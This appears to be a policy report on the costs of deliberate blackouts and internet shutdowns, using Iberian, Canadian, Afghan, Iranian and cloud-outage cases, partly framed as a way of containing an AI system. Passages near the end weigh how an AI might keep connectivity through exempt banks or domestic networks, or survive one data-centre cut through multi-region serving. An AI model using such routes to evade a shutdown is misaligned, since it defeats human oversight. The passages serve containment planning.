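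Mobile coverage was at its worst between 21:00 and 22:00. By midnight, grid operators had restored 61% of electricity demand, according to BOE (2025), Spain's official gazette, and by 07:00 they had restored 99.95%. As power returned to each area, its base stations restarted, which helped engineers restore the rest of the grid.

EU Regulation 2017/2196 requires grid companies involved in restoration to have voice links that work for at least 24 hours without outside power, so they don't depend only on public phone networks. Twenty-four hours is enough if engineers start restoring the grid at once, as they do after an accident. If a government deliberately kept the power off for three days, engineers would have to start after the public networks had been down for two days, and their own links might have failed as well. The government would have to keep those links supplied with fuel throughout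 the cut.

### From the first minute to the second week

The observed entries below come from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. The modelled ones are Ofcom's calculations or rough projections from the capacity of batteries, tanks and fuel stores. Nearly all entries after the first day are modelled, because both countries had their power back by then.

| Time since the cut | What fails | Observed or modelled |
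|---|---|---|
| First minute | Traffic lights, lifts, home routers and base stations without backup | Observed |
| 30 minutes | Mobile coverage is shrinking across the country | Observed |
| 1 hour | About a third of people in Britain can't make an emergency call | Modelled |
| 2 hours | Over 10% of mobile users in Portugal have no service | Observed |
| 4 hours | One Portuguese network has lost over 90% of its users | Observed |
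| 4 hours | Batteries run out in newer British broadband cabinets | Modelled |
| 8 to 10 hours | Over half of mobile users in many Spanish regions have no service | Observed |
| 24 hours | Voice links between grid companies start to fail if nobody refuels them | Modelled |
| Days 2 and 3 | Taps run dry in many areas that depend on pumps, and sewage overflows are widespread | Modelled |
| Days 4 to 7 | Emergency radio stops where generators run out of fuel | Modelled |
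| Second week | Phones, water and radio work only at sites with regular fuel deliveries and generators that haven't broken down | Modelled |

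## What happens to payments, food and fuel?

A one-day blackout stops much of a country's buying and selling but doesn't cause a real shortage of food or fuel. When Spain lost power in April 2025, household spending fell by about a third that day, but people made up more than half of the loss within two days. A blackout of a week or more would be much more serious, because shops hold limited stock and the lorries that restock them need diesel.

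### From the till to the bank

A card payment usually involves the customer, the shop, the shop's payment company (the acquirer) and the bank that issued the card, according to *Offline payments*, a guide from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank. The shop's terminal sends a request through the acquirer to the issuing bank, which checks the balance and the risk of fraud before approving the payment. The banks settle with each other later, usually the next day in Spain.

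*The impact of the 28 April 2025 blackout on Spain's payment systems* (Cremades, Esandi and Pérez, 2025), a study for the Banco de España, the country's central bank, examines how each part of this chain performed.

| Step | What it needs | What happened in the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Till, scales and invoicing software | Mains power or a generator | Stopped in most small shops |
| Card terminal | A charged battery | Rarely the problem, since batteries last about 24 hours in average use |
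| Link from the shop to the acquirer | A working phone or internet connection | Failed in many areas, in some until two hours after the power returned |
| Computers that process the payment | Power and outside connections | Kept running on backup power, but some connections failed |
| Issuing bank | Power and outside connections | Had backup power, though many customers couldn't reach its app |
| Settlement between banks | Power and connections between data centres | Worked normally, with occasional delays |

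Card payments therefore failed mainly at the shop and its connection. At small retailers they fell by more than 80% at the worst moments, while at large retailers they were almost normal in the early afternoon. Large shops more often had generators, and some could accept cards offline. The system that settles large payments between euro-area banks also ran normally, but its computers are in Italy and Germany, which still had power. In a Europe-wide cut, those computers would need generators too.

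In an offline payment, the customer inserts the card and enters the PIN, and the chip approves the purchase without contacting the bank, up to a limit the bank set in advance. The terminal stores the transaction and sends it when the connection returns. Nobody can check the balance in the meantime, so banks and shops have to agree who bears the loss if the account is empty. In Spain only some large retailers use offline payments, mostly to get through brief communications failures.

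Since 1 July 2026, most adults in Sweden with a card from a participating bank have been able to pay offline for essential goods during a data outage of up to seven days. The scheme covers food, medicines and fuel at manned petrol stations, and works only with a physical card and a PIN, according to the Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026). It would help much more in a network cut than in a blackout, because a shop still needs electricity to run its tills and recharge its terminals.

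### Cash machines and cash at home

Cash machines were little help in Spain. They can't dispense money without a connection, and fewer than 4% have an alternative power source. Most of the others have a battery that lasts 10 to 20 minutes, just long enough to shut down safely. Some machines that still worked ran out of banknotes, according to *How do we pay when the power goes out?* (González Constán, 2026). Payments through Bizum, a Spanish service for sending money by phone, fell by more than 75%.

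People therefore relied on the cash they already had. *Keep calm and carry cash* (Faella and Zamora-Pérez, 2025), a European Central Bank article, cites a survey in which 39% of Spaniards said they kept a cash reserve at home. Authorities in the Netherlands, Austria and Finland suggest about €70 to €100 per household member, or enough for 72 hours of essentials. The Riksbank's *New recommendations for public payment preparedness* advises 1,000 kronor (roughly €90) per adult for a week. The Swedish advice assumes much lower daily spending, so the cash might not last the week if a household has to buy most of its food.

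Spain may have coped better than some of its neighbours would, because 57% of people there used cash in shops every day in 2025, González Constán reports. Across the euro area, cards have now overtaken cash in shops, according to *Cards overtake cash at eurozone points of sale* (Koroes, 2026).

A blackout also makes people want more cash. Withdrawals rose sharply on the Spanish islands, which never lost power. On the mainland, withdrawals in the following days were about 40% higher than Faella and Zamora-Pérez predicted from past patterns. If a government announced a power cut in advance, people might empty many cash machines before it began.

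More than 70% of central banks consider a 24-hour total outage of the main payment systems a critical or significant threat to financial stability, according to Chlup's *Centrální banky se bojí kyberútoků na platební systémy*. Spain's blackout didn't show whether they are right, because the central systems kept working and only customers and shops lost access to them.

### How much spending did Spain lose?

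The most complete estimate is CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail*. The bank's economists used its card records to compare the mainland with the islands and the other Spanish territories that kept their power. Spending in the two areas had followed a very similar pattern before the blackout, so they treated the difference on 28 April as the effect of the blackout. For cash withdrawals, they compared the mainland with an ordinary Monday instead, because people on the islands had rushed to take out cash.

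| Type of spending | Fall on the day | Net fall after two days of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Cards in shops (mainland) | 42% | 18% |
| Online shopping (all Spain) | 54% | 28% |
| Cash withdrawals (mainland) | 34% | 15% |
| All household spending (all Spain) | 34% | 15% |

The total fell less than card spending because direct debits and ordinary bank transfers continued almost as usual. Within two days the fall shrank from 34% to 15%, which means people recovered about 56% of the lost spending. CaixaBank can see when people withdraw cash but not when they spend it, so it assumed that cash spending recovered like card spending. If people paid with cash they kept at home on the day of the blackout, the true fall in spending was smaller than 34%.

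Other data are broadly consistent. BBVA Research's *The blackout in real time* (2025) found card spending by its customers in the affected areas 41 percentage points below normal. Cremades and colleagues found a larger fall of 55%, from €757 million to €340 million, but they counted only payments from noon onwards, while CaixaBank's figure includes a normal morning. They also found that card payments were 9% above normal the day after the blackout and 33% above normal the day after that. Part of the 33% may be ordinary shopping before the 1 May holiday, because their comparison days did not come just before a holiday. Daily sales records from the Spanish tax agency, the Agencia Tributaria, also show that firms recovered some of their losses the day after the blackout.

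People couldn't postpone all of their spending. Few ate an extra restaurant lunch to replace the one they had missed, and CaixaBank Research estimated that spending on catering fell by 57%. Some regions in the centre and north-east recovered more than 60% of their lost spending in two days, while Galicia recovered only 30%.

CaixaBank's estimate of the cost to the economy, just under €400 million, follows from the 15% net fall. Household spending is about 55% of Spanish output, and 15% of 55% is about 8% of a day's output. The estimate assumes that exports, investment and public spending lost nothing, which is too optimistic. Volkswagen's plant in Navarra alone lost production of about 1,400 cars (Powell, 2025, *Spain, Portugal count toll from mass blackout*). At an assumed €20,000 each, those cars would be worth €28 million, although the plant could have made some of them later with overtime.

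### How food reaches the shops

Supermarkets receive much of their food just in time, meaning shortly before they expect to sell it. The till records each sale, software forecasts what the shop will need and sends an order to a warehouse, and other software shows staff where to find the goods and plans the lorries' routes. Just-in-time delivery keeps food fresh and saves storage space, but a failure at any stage can leave shelves empty while the warehouse is full.

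As a rough guide, a supermarket holds enough fresh food for a few days and enough tins and dry goods for a week or more at normal rates of sale. Its warehouses hold more. Panic buying would shorten these times. If customers bought pasta at three times the usual rate, a nine-day supply would last three days. Powell reports that many people rushed to stock up during the Iberian blackout.

Chilled food spoils first. A closed household refrigerator keeps food safe for about four hours and a full freezer for about two days. Large, well-insulated cold stores warm up more slowly, but open display cabinets in shops warm up quickly. The Spanish meat industry put its losses from failed refrigeration at up to €190 million, according to Powell. That is nearly half of CaixaBank's total for the whole economy, which didn't count spoiled stock. The meat figure is the industry's own upper limit, but it suggests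 that even a ten-hour blackout can destroy a lot of food.

Large grocers already use machine learning to forecast sales, place orders, plan routes and reduce prices on food near its expiry date. There are few good figures on how much of the food supply depends on it, and some software sold as AI follows fixed rules. If the forecasts stopped, a shop could repeat last week's order, which would waste some food and leave some gaps on the shelves. Losing the warehouse software would be worse, because staff might not know where the stock was. In June 2025 a cyberattack on the American wholesaler United Natural Foods left gaps on the shelves at Whole Foods shops, even though the power was on. A cut aimed at AI computing could have a similar effect if a grocer's warehouse software ran in the same data centres.

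### Why petrol stations stop

Petrol stations need electric pumps to bring fuel up from underground tanks. They also need working tills and card payments, so a station with a generator may still only be able to take cash. Although most Spanish stations had stopped working, card spending at petrol stations from noon onwards fell by only 46%, compared with 63% at supermarkets. This was probably because drivers queued at the stations still working and others reopened when power returned in the evening.

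A network cut would leave the pumps running, but drivers might have trouble paying, as many Canadians did during the 2022 outage at the phone company Rogers. Sweden's offline payment scheme covers only staffed stations, so drivers who rely on unstaffed ones would have to go elsewhere.

Deliveries can continue for a while after filling stations stop pumping. A lorry with a full 400-litre tank that burns 30 litres per 100 kilometres can travel about 1,300 kilometres, or roughly three days' work at 400 kilometres a day. Some haulage companies have their own fuel tanks, but the pumps need power too. Once that fuel runs out, food deliveries compete for diesel with the generators at hospitals and phone masts.

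Refineries also take time to recover. Powell reports that the oil company Repsol was still working to restart its five Spanish refineries two days after the blackout. This needn't cause a shortage, because European countries must keep emergency oil stocks equal to about 90 days of net imports. But that fuel would be difficult to pump out of storage and deliver during a power cut.

### When does disruption become shortage?

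Within hours, people without cash would be unable to buy food, even if shops were full. Fresh and chilled food would probably run short across a blacked-out region on the second or third day. Staple foods would follow towards the end of the first week, as lorries ran out of diesel and shops sold out of dry goods. In a network cut, food would stay cold and fuel would still flow, so staples might last longer if shops could take payment and reorder by hand.

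Only the first day of this timetable is based on measurements from the 2025 blackout. The rest is estimated from typical stocks and fuel tanks, and could be wrong by several days in either direction. The authorities' 72-hour and seven-day figures are planning targets, so they don't resolve this uncertainty. Outside help would also make a large difference. After Hurricane Maria, ships brought food and diesel to Puerto Rico from places that still had electricity.

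### Food production after a global loss of power

A worldwide cut lasting many months would reduce how much food farms grow. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates the reduction after a disaster, such as a solar storm or a coordinated cyberattack, that disables electricity and most industry around the world for more than a year.

The researchers divided the world's farmland into cells about nine kilometres wide at the equator and fitted an equation relating each cell's yield to its fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, allowing for climate and soil. The equation predicts the logarithm of the yield, so each lost input multiplies the yield by a fixed factor. For example, if losing irrigation leaves 80% of a crop and losing machinery leaves 70%, losing both leaves 56%.

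| | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Farm machinery | Normal, using stored diesel | None |
| Nitrogen fertiliser and pesticides | About a tenth of normal | None |
| Irrigation | None that needs powered pumps | None that needs powered pumps |
| Manure | Only from working cattle | Only from working cattle |
| Wheat yield | Down 37% | Down 48% |
| Maize yield | Down 30% | Down 48% |
| Rice yield | Down 32% | Down 35% |
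| Soybean yield | Down 15% | Down 42% |

The estimate for the first year may be too hopeful. The model allocates about three-quarters of the world's stored diesel to farmers, which leaves little for lorries, ships and generators. It also leaves out improved crop varieties because the data weren't good enough, and Moersdorf and colleagues say this probably understates the losses. The equation may also be unreliable because it compares farms in different places instead of following the same farm as it loses its inputs. For rice, it implies that yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides, which is hard to believe.

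Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, then estimated what these losses would do to trade. They reduced each country's exports in proportion to its later-year yields, so a 30% fall in wheat yield meant 30% less wheat exported. Most countries lost 25% to 50% of their imports of the four crops, which supply about 60% of the world's calories. Jehn and colleagues call this the minimum change to expect from the fall in yields, because they left out export bans and the loss of transport. A government short of food would probably keep more of its harvest at home.

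A shutdown of a few days or weeks wouldn't cause these losses, since fertiliser plants could reopen and most fields would still have their crops. But if a two-week cut came during planting, harvest or a summer drought, farmers in the affected region could lose part of a year's crop. Livestock are at risk much sooner. In hot weather, chickens in large sheds can die within hours if the electric fans stop.

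## What does it cost to cut the internet and leave the power on?

A network cut leaves refrigerators, water pumps and ventilators running, so it should do less harm than a blackout of the same area and length. A blackout also takes down most phone and internet service within hours, so it causes nearly all the harm of a network cut as well as its own. But a network cut can still stop emergency calls, card payments, bank transfers, flights and customs checks. The harm depends partly on whether the cut also stops telephone calls, which often rely on the same equipment as the internet.

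### Canada, July 2022

Early on 8 July 2022, staff at the Canadian phone company Rogers deleted a filter that limited how much routing information reached its central routers. Routing information tells equipment where to send data. The excess crashed the routers within minutes. Mobile and fixed lines both ran through them, so more than 12 million customers lost service. The outage lasted 26 hours, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the Canadian telecoms regulator.

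Many Rogers customers couldn't reach 911, although rival networks were working normally. A mobile phone usually switches to another company's network for an emergency call when it loses its own. But Rogers' masts were still transmitting, so many phones stayed connected to a network that couldn't complete the call. A deliberate cut at the centre of a network could have the same effect. Rogers took almost four hours to warn the companies that carry 911 calls, and public emergency alerts couldn't reach its mobile customers. Malone (2023) writes in a newspaper opinion piece, *Internal CRTC files show poor probe of Rogers outage*, that one person died, but this is weak evidence that the outage caused the death.

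The outage also affected people who weren't Rogers customers. Interac, the Canadian debit card system, used Rogers' network, so businesses couldn't accept Interac payments and some took only cash, according to MobileSyrup's *Rogers’ July 2022 outage, one year on* (2023). Hospitals, energy companies and transport services also bought connections from Rogers.

Rogers' engineers were slow to repair the network because they relied on it. They couldn't reach the failed equipment remotely or phone each other, so the company sent people to the sites and gave staff SIM cards from its competitors. Finding the cause took about 14 hours. Engineers then had to limit how fast phones reconnected, because millions registering at once could have overloaded the system again. A government that ordered a cut would at least know the cause, but it would need separate communications to reverse it, and a nationwide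 cut would leave no competitor's network to use.

### Afghanistan, September 2025

At 5 pm on 29 September 2025, Afghanistan's Taliban authorities cut the internet, mobile calls and text messages across a country of about 44 million people. Service returned 48 hours later. *Out of reach* (2025), a briefing by the UN mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA), draws on interviews with 111 people affected by this cut and earlier provincial cuts.

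Health workers told UNAMA about nine deaths of babies and children:

- In Laghman, a hospital's ambulance broke down and staff couldn't call for another. A pregnant woman with severe bleeding waited hours for a transfer, and her baby died.
- In Zabul, three children died because the hospital couldn't ask their relatives to bring blood from the blood bank.
- In Badghis, five malnourished children died on the first night because an understaffed hospital couldn't summon its doctors.

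An aid organisation also reported that at least two elderly people died after delays at a border crossing. These are individual accounts, so they can't give a national death toll, and some of the patients might have died anyway. But all nine children's deaths involved a phone call that nobody could make. Most of those children might have survived a cut that stopped internet data but left ordinary calls working.

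Almost all banks closed and cash machines stopped working. Hundreds of lorries waited at the Zaranj border crossing because customs officers couldn't process their records. Police communicated by high-frequency radio and motorcycle messenger. The authorities gave no reason for the cut, and rumours spread that American troops had landed or that there had been a coup. Radio and television stations that didn't transmit over the internet stayed on the air, so a government could use them to explain a deliberate cut.

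### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Iran cut its population off from the global internet three times in less than a year. The first cut came during the 12-day war with Israel in June 2025, DW reported. The second lasted 20 days in January 2026, during mass protests. The third began with the US and Israeli attacks on 28 February and ended in late May, when access returned under heavy restrictions, according to OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). During the third cut, international connectivity was about 1% of its pre-war level. SBS (2026) reported that the monitoring group NetBlocks called this cut the longest nationwide outage ever recorded.

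Iran could sustain the cut for almost three months partly because it has a domestic network that works without outside connections. The network was slow but carried some basic services, state-controlled messaging and news. In January the authorities disconnected even this network for a time, according to StrategyPage's *Iranian Internal Communications During The War* (2026). They later restored much of its capacity, while international access remained restricted.

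Businesses that relied on foreign services or customers did badly. StrategyPage reports that online sales fell by 80% during the shutdown. Officials put the loss at at least $35 million a day, according to Iran International (2026). At that rate, the third cut would have cost about $3 billion. A cut with a low daily cost can become expensive if it is tolerable enough to continue.

### How to estimate the cost

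The usual method comes from the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation. West (2016), in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, multiplies a country's annual output by the fraction of the year that the shutdown lasts and by the digital economy's share of output. He then applies a multiplier for the effect on other businesses. His American example implies that for each dollar lost directly, the rest of the economy loses another $1.54.

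For a one-day shutdown of the whole United States, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The digital economy produced $4.9 trillion in 2024, or 18% of US output, according to ITIF's *US Digital Economy Output Reached 18 Percent of GDP in 2024* (2026).
2. One day is 1/365 of a year, so the direct loss is about $13.4 billion.
3. The multiplier adds $20.7 billion, for a total of about $34 billion.

That is a little under half of what the United States produces in a day. Even on the low estimate, the 2003 blackout cost nearly a full day's output for each American affected, so the method supports the view that a network cut is cheaper than a power cut.

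But the result depends heavily on the share. West used 6% for the United States in 2016. With that share and 2024 output, the direct loss would be $4.5 billion and the total about $11 billion. The digital economy has grown since 2016, but much of the difference between the shares comes from what each source counts. ITIF's figure covers companies that sell digital products, which are not always the companies that would have to stop without the internet. It includes computer hardware makers, many of whose factories could keep working for a day. It leaves out most of the trade of an ordinary supermarket, which might have to turn away customers without cash.

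The multiplier is also doubtful for a short cut, because it comes from a 2009 study that estimated how many other jobs each internet job supports. Those jobs don't disappear when the internet is off for a day. The formula also doesn't subtract activity that people make up later. After Spain's 2025 blackout, people made up nearly half of their lost online shopping within two days. The $34 billion total for a one-day cut is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, unless card payments fail across the country.

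### Why published estimates disagree

The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet access, uses a statistical method instead. It predicts shutdowns from conflicts, elections and earlier shutdowns, then estimates how the predicted shutdowns relate to output, controlling for factors such as inflation and education. In a worked example, it estimates that a ten-day shutdown in India in 2021 would cost $83 million (Internet Society, 2025). West's method, with the same output figure and the 5.6% digital share he lists for India, gives about $15.6 billion before the multiplier, nearly 190 times as much.

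The Internet Society's figure is too low for a nationwide cut. The formula multiplies the loss by the share of a year's shutdowns that were national or regional rather than blocks on particular services (35% in the example). That adjustment makes no sense if officials already know they are cutting everything, and without it the estimate is $237 million. India's shutdowns are nearly all regional, according to the Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026), so there is also little experience of a national one from which to estimate.

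By contrast, an earlier version of the method probably overstates the cost. In *Net Loss*, Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem (2024) studied 92 countries and found that each extra day of shutdown was associated with a loss of $86.58 per person. Average income in the countries with shutdowns was about $7,500 a year, or roughly $20 a day. A one-day shutdown can't plausibly destroy four days' income, so the figure probably includes damage from the conflicts and unrest that accompany shutdowns. Tagat and colleagues say West's method may also overestimate costs, because it doesn't account for other causes of changes in output.

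Cost estimates for a single shutdown can differ widely. A member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put the direct cost of the 2026 cut at $30 million to $40 million a day. RFE/RL reports that he put indirect damage at another $70 million to $80 million, while StrategyPage gives the same range as the total. Another industry official, Abbas Ashtiani, estimated $10 million to $15 million a day according to Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock*, but $30 million to $35 million according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran's internet curbs cost digital economy $1bn since late February* (2026). Both articles also give a total of about $1 billion for roughly the first seven weeks, or about $20 million a day, which is outside both of his reported ranges.

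Worldwide totals also depend on what counts as a shutdown. Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* puts that year's cost at $19.7 billion, including $11.9 billion for Russia. Nearly a third of the Russian figure comes from a restriction that stopped many foreign web pages from loading beyond the first 16 kilobytes or so. Top10VPN counted this as a blocked platform and calls the result a high-level approximation. It leaves out social media blocks once they have lasted a year, assuming that people have moved to other services. Top10VPN isn't a neutral source, because it campaigns against shutdowns and reviews tools for getting around censorship.

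### Deaths and informal trade

None of these methods puts a value on deaths, because they all start from economic output. If a child dies because a hospital can't call a doctor, the estimated cost stays the same. Nobody appears to have estimated excess deaths for the Canadian or Afghan outages, and doing so for Iran would be difficult because the cuts there coincided with mass killings and war.

Cost estimates also leave out most informal trade, because little of the income from it is likely to appear in official statistics. UNAMA interviewed a rickshaw driver whose customers couldn't call him and a woman who had to take taxis between shops to sell her milk and cheese before they spoiled. Many Afghan women, whom the Taliban have barred from most work outside the home, sell goods through Instagram and Facebook. Shopkeepers also stopped giving credit, so people without cash had trouble buying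 food even from shops that had never used the internet.

### How often governments do it

Governments and armed groups imposed at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and the highest annual count so far, according to *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026). Access Now, a digital rights group, and its partners compiled the counts. Conflict triggered 125 of the 2025 shutdowns, protests and political instability 64, elections 12 and school exams 11, with some shutdowns counted under more than one trigger. Authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest-related shutdowns.

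These numbers overstate how often governments cut a whole country's connection, because they include local cuts and blocks on a single app. The Wire's *India, Asia-Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* (2026) notes that the United States and Lithuania joined the list for the first time in 2025, but each had only one entry. The numbers also undercount some nationwide disruptions, because Access Now treats each exam period as one shutdown. Iraq's six exam-related entries cover 36 separate nationwide disruptions. Top10VPN, which counts only major government-imposed outages, found 212 in 28 countries.

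### Who keeps a connection

Governments often spare the services they need most. The Taliban cut fibre connections in several Afghan provinces in mid-September 2025, then later reconnected some government offices, banks, consulates, commercial centres and UN offices while others stayed offline. The nationwide cut two weeks later had no such exemptions and ended after two days. Iran, which has a domestic network, kept its shutdown going for months. Exemptions probably make a long shutdown easier for a government to bear, though two countries are too few to prove it.

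Exemptions are technically possible because internet providers announce which addresses they can reach. A provider can withdraw the announcements for most of its customers, which cuts them off from the rest of the internet, and keep announcing the addresses of a ministry or bank. A government can also limit what is blocked, where and for how long. During exams in 2025, Jordan blocked only messaging apps, for no more than 90 minutes at a time, from a few masts near exam centres.

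These exemptions would be riskier in a cut meant to contain an AI system. The system might be able to reach an exempt bank's computers and use their connection, whereas a protester gains little from the bank being online. An Iranian-style cut would also leave a system in a domestic data centre connected to everything else on the domestic network. Officials would have to choose between a cut that spares hospitals and payments and one that fully isolates the AI system.

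### Would a richer country do the same?

Officials have cut national internet access despite the heavy damage, but mostly to stay in power or control information. They receive much of the benefit, while shopkeepers and patients bear most of the harm. In an AI emergency, the public would benefit, but the benefit might be invisible because nobody could be sure what the AI system would have done otherwise. An elected government would also have to explain a loss of billions of dollars a day to voters who had just been unable to pay for food.

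Iran was also better prepared for a shutdown than most rich countries would be, because it had already used shutdowns repeatedly and had a domestic network ready. Most rich countries have no similar experience of a nationwide cut, and their companies depend on foreign cloud services that a domestic network wouldn't replace. Even Iran may not be able to keep using shutdowns indefinitely. The University of Melbourne's *Why Iran can't afford to shut down the internet forever* argues that each one does serious economic and political damage, partly because blocking secure connections disrupts company payments and email.

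A rich country might still accept a cut of a few hours, especially if offline card payments and emergency calls kept working. Sweden's offline payment scheme would help with payments. For emergency calls, Xona Partners recommend that Rogers test whether its customers' phones can switch to other networks to reach 911 when its central equipment fails but its masts are still on. Switching would help only if another network was still running, so officials who cut every network at once would need to keep a separate path open for emergency calls.

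## Can AI computing be switched off without the services that share its data centres?

The largest AI campuses seem to run little besides AI, so a government could probably cut their power without directly disconnecting a bank or a hospital. In a cloud region, AI chips share buildings and networks with ordinary servers that process payments, store hospital records and run government websites, so cutting power to the region would stop those services too. AI companies use both kinds of site, so the harm from a cut depends on which sites officials need to switch off.

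### Campuses built for AI

The New Carlisle campus in Indiana is about as separate from other computing as a large site can be. Amazon owns the chips, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) lists Anthropic as the only user. If officials cut power to the campus, the losses would fall mainly on Amazon, Anthropic and Anthropic's customers.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of a large AI data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) of computing capacity, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and utilities. If the servers last five years and everything else lasts twenty, each idle day at New Carlisle would waste roughly $17 million, not counting lost sales. Even if the true cost were ten times as high, it would be less than 2% of the $10 billion or more that a day without power would cost Texas.

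Other large sites may be less separate from ordinary services. According to GlobeSt (2026), Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio began in 2017 as a conventional data centre and switched to AI in early 2025. It may still do some other work. Epoch AI notes that companies can also divide a site among several users. Cutting the power to such a site would stop all their work.

Different companies' sites can also be close together. While searching satellite images for part of Prometheus, Epoch AI's researchers found AWS and Microsoft data centres nearby. If one substation supplies several companies, engineers would have to disconnect a single customer's line instead of the whole substation.

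In a data centre that also runs other services, the operator could switch off only the racks that hold AI chips. This would be the narrowest physical cut, but it would need the operator's cooperation, because an electricity company can usually disconnect only the whole building.

### Where companies train models and answer users

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, which is one reason companies build giant campuses. Answering a user's request, called inference, takes far fewer chips, so companies can spread this work over many sites.

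The same campus often both trains AI models and runs them for users. New Carlisle belongs to Project Rainier, a group of Amazon sites that Anthropic uses. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that most of the project's chips serve users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic trains models on some of these chips in the evening and pauses the training during the day, when more people use Claude. The project's sites are in Indiana, Pennsylvania and Mississippi, so a cut at New Carlisle, in Indiana, would leave the chips in Pennsylvania and Mississippi running.

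Officials could therefore interrupt a training run by cutting off one or a few campuses, but withdrawing a model that people already use would be much harder. Anthropic also sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services, and AWS can automatically send a customer's request to another region when the nearest one is busy. If New Carlisle lost power, Claude would probably become slower or unavailable to some customers while other data centres kept running it.

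At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centres with 15.7 GW of computing capacity. Its newer estimate for Colossus 2 is 1,246 MW, more than New Carlisle. These two sites, together with Abilene, Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, have about 4,400 MW, or 28% of the tracked capacity. Leaving all five idle would waste about $70 million of equipment a day.

Those five sites have roughly 13% of the world's AI computing, assuming that computing is proportional to power and that Epoch AI's tracker covers 46% of the total, as Epoch estimates. The coverage could be anywhere from 30% to 79%, which would put the five sites' share between 8% and 22%. Cutting off all 99 sites at once would probably still leave about half of the world's AI computing switched on. Nobody has published how much of the rest is in cloud regions, or what share of any leading model's answers comes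 from those regions.

### What happens when a cloud region fails

AWS's region in Northern Virginia failed late on 19 October 2025 and took about fourteen and a half hours to recover. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. Other software finds DynamoDB by looking up its internet addresses, and AWS runs several copies of a program that keeps the list of addresses current. One copy was running late and replaced a new list with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left DynamoDB with no addresses until engineers fixed the problem by hand.

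AWS restored the database in about three hours, but its Northern Virginia region took much longer to recover. The system that manages AWS's servers had accumulated so much unfinished work that it couldn't catch up, and AWS had no established procedure for fixing this. Customers had trouble starting new servers for most of the outage. People who phoned companies that used Amazon's call-centre software heard busy tones or silence. Briefly's *AWS DNS error hits DynamoDB, causing problems for multiple services and customers* lists Venmo, Lyft and Zoom among the services that had outages. Some AWS customers in other regions couldn't sign in because AWS checked their identity in Northern Virginia.

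Servers already running stayed up, so an AI system on one of them might not have stopped. A power cut would stop those servers too and probably disrupt more services than this outage did.

Companies have had plenty of warning about relying on Northern Virginia. Of the 18 major failures AWS has listed since 2011, 11 were there.

Estimates of the cost of the October 2025 failure are rough. The insurance analytics firm CyberCube estimated insured losses at $38 million to $581 million, but many businesses have no insurance against cloud failures, and policies often pay only after several hours. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) cites a New Relic survey in which the average cost of a serious outage was $1.85 million an hour. At that rate, a business would lose about $27 million in fourteen and a half hours, and 22 such businesses would lose more than CyberCube's upper estimate.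 But New Relic sells software for monitoring outages, and its average is probably too high for most AWS customers. The total cost was probably hundreds of millions of dollars or more, but well below that of a regional blackout.

Four other outages show how differently cloud services can fail:

| Outage | Cause | Duration | Who lost service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, worldwide, 29 October 2025 | Faulty settings in the network that delivers websites | Over 8 hours | Microsoft 365 and Xbox users, thousands of customer websites |
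| AWS, United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, March 2026 | Drone strikes | Further disruption weeks later | Customers of the damaged data centres |
| Google, London, 20 October 2026 | Power failure in one zone | 6 to 8 hours | Banks, courts, hospitals, delivery companies |
| Microsoft, worldwide, 12–14 November 2026 | Network upgrade and a hidden software bug | Over 24 hours | Governments, courts, police, airlines, banks |

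The London failure is the closest to a deliberate cut. Haranas reports that an underground cable fault cut off power to one of the region's three zones, and that a badly configured controller delayed the return of power. Google Cloud's *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026) advised affected customers to move to another zone or region if they could.

Many customers evidently couldn't move to another zone quickly. Ingham's *Google Cloud outage in London hits Revolut, Lloyds and DPD* (2026) reports that the failure disrupted card payments at the online bank Revolut. Revolut also listed 27 services as partly unavailable in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *A Power Event Affected 38 Products in Google Cloud’s London Region* (2026). A power failure in a single zone can therefore disrupt a bank's services in several countries. If a government cut off the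 whole region, customers would have no working zone there to move to.

After the drone strikes in the Gulf, AWS customers moved their work to data centres elsewhere. An AI company could do the same if a government cut off one region, so the government might have to cut off several to keep a model offline.

Both Microsoft failures were in systems that serve many regions, so they give some idea of what would happen if a large provider had to shut down everywhere, but they are a poor guide to the loss of a single region. The first failure affected all of Microsoft's cloud regions and at least 20 of its cloud services, according to The Stack. Mintlify's *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage* (2025) names Heathrow Airport, Alaska Airlines and the Scottish Parliament among the organisations affected, though Mintlify is a software company and gives little evidence for the list.

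The November 2026 outage was larger. Users in 74 countries and territories reported problems within an hour, according to ABC News' *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage* (2026). A judge in Manchester halted a trial, and British police couldn't receive crime reports online. Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, failed along with the company's email. Haranas also lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations affected. Companies that resell Microsoft's services said customers had lost millions of dollars, but nobody appears to have published a reliable total of the losses from either Microsoft outage.

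### How regulators designate critical providers

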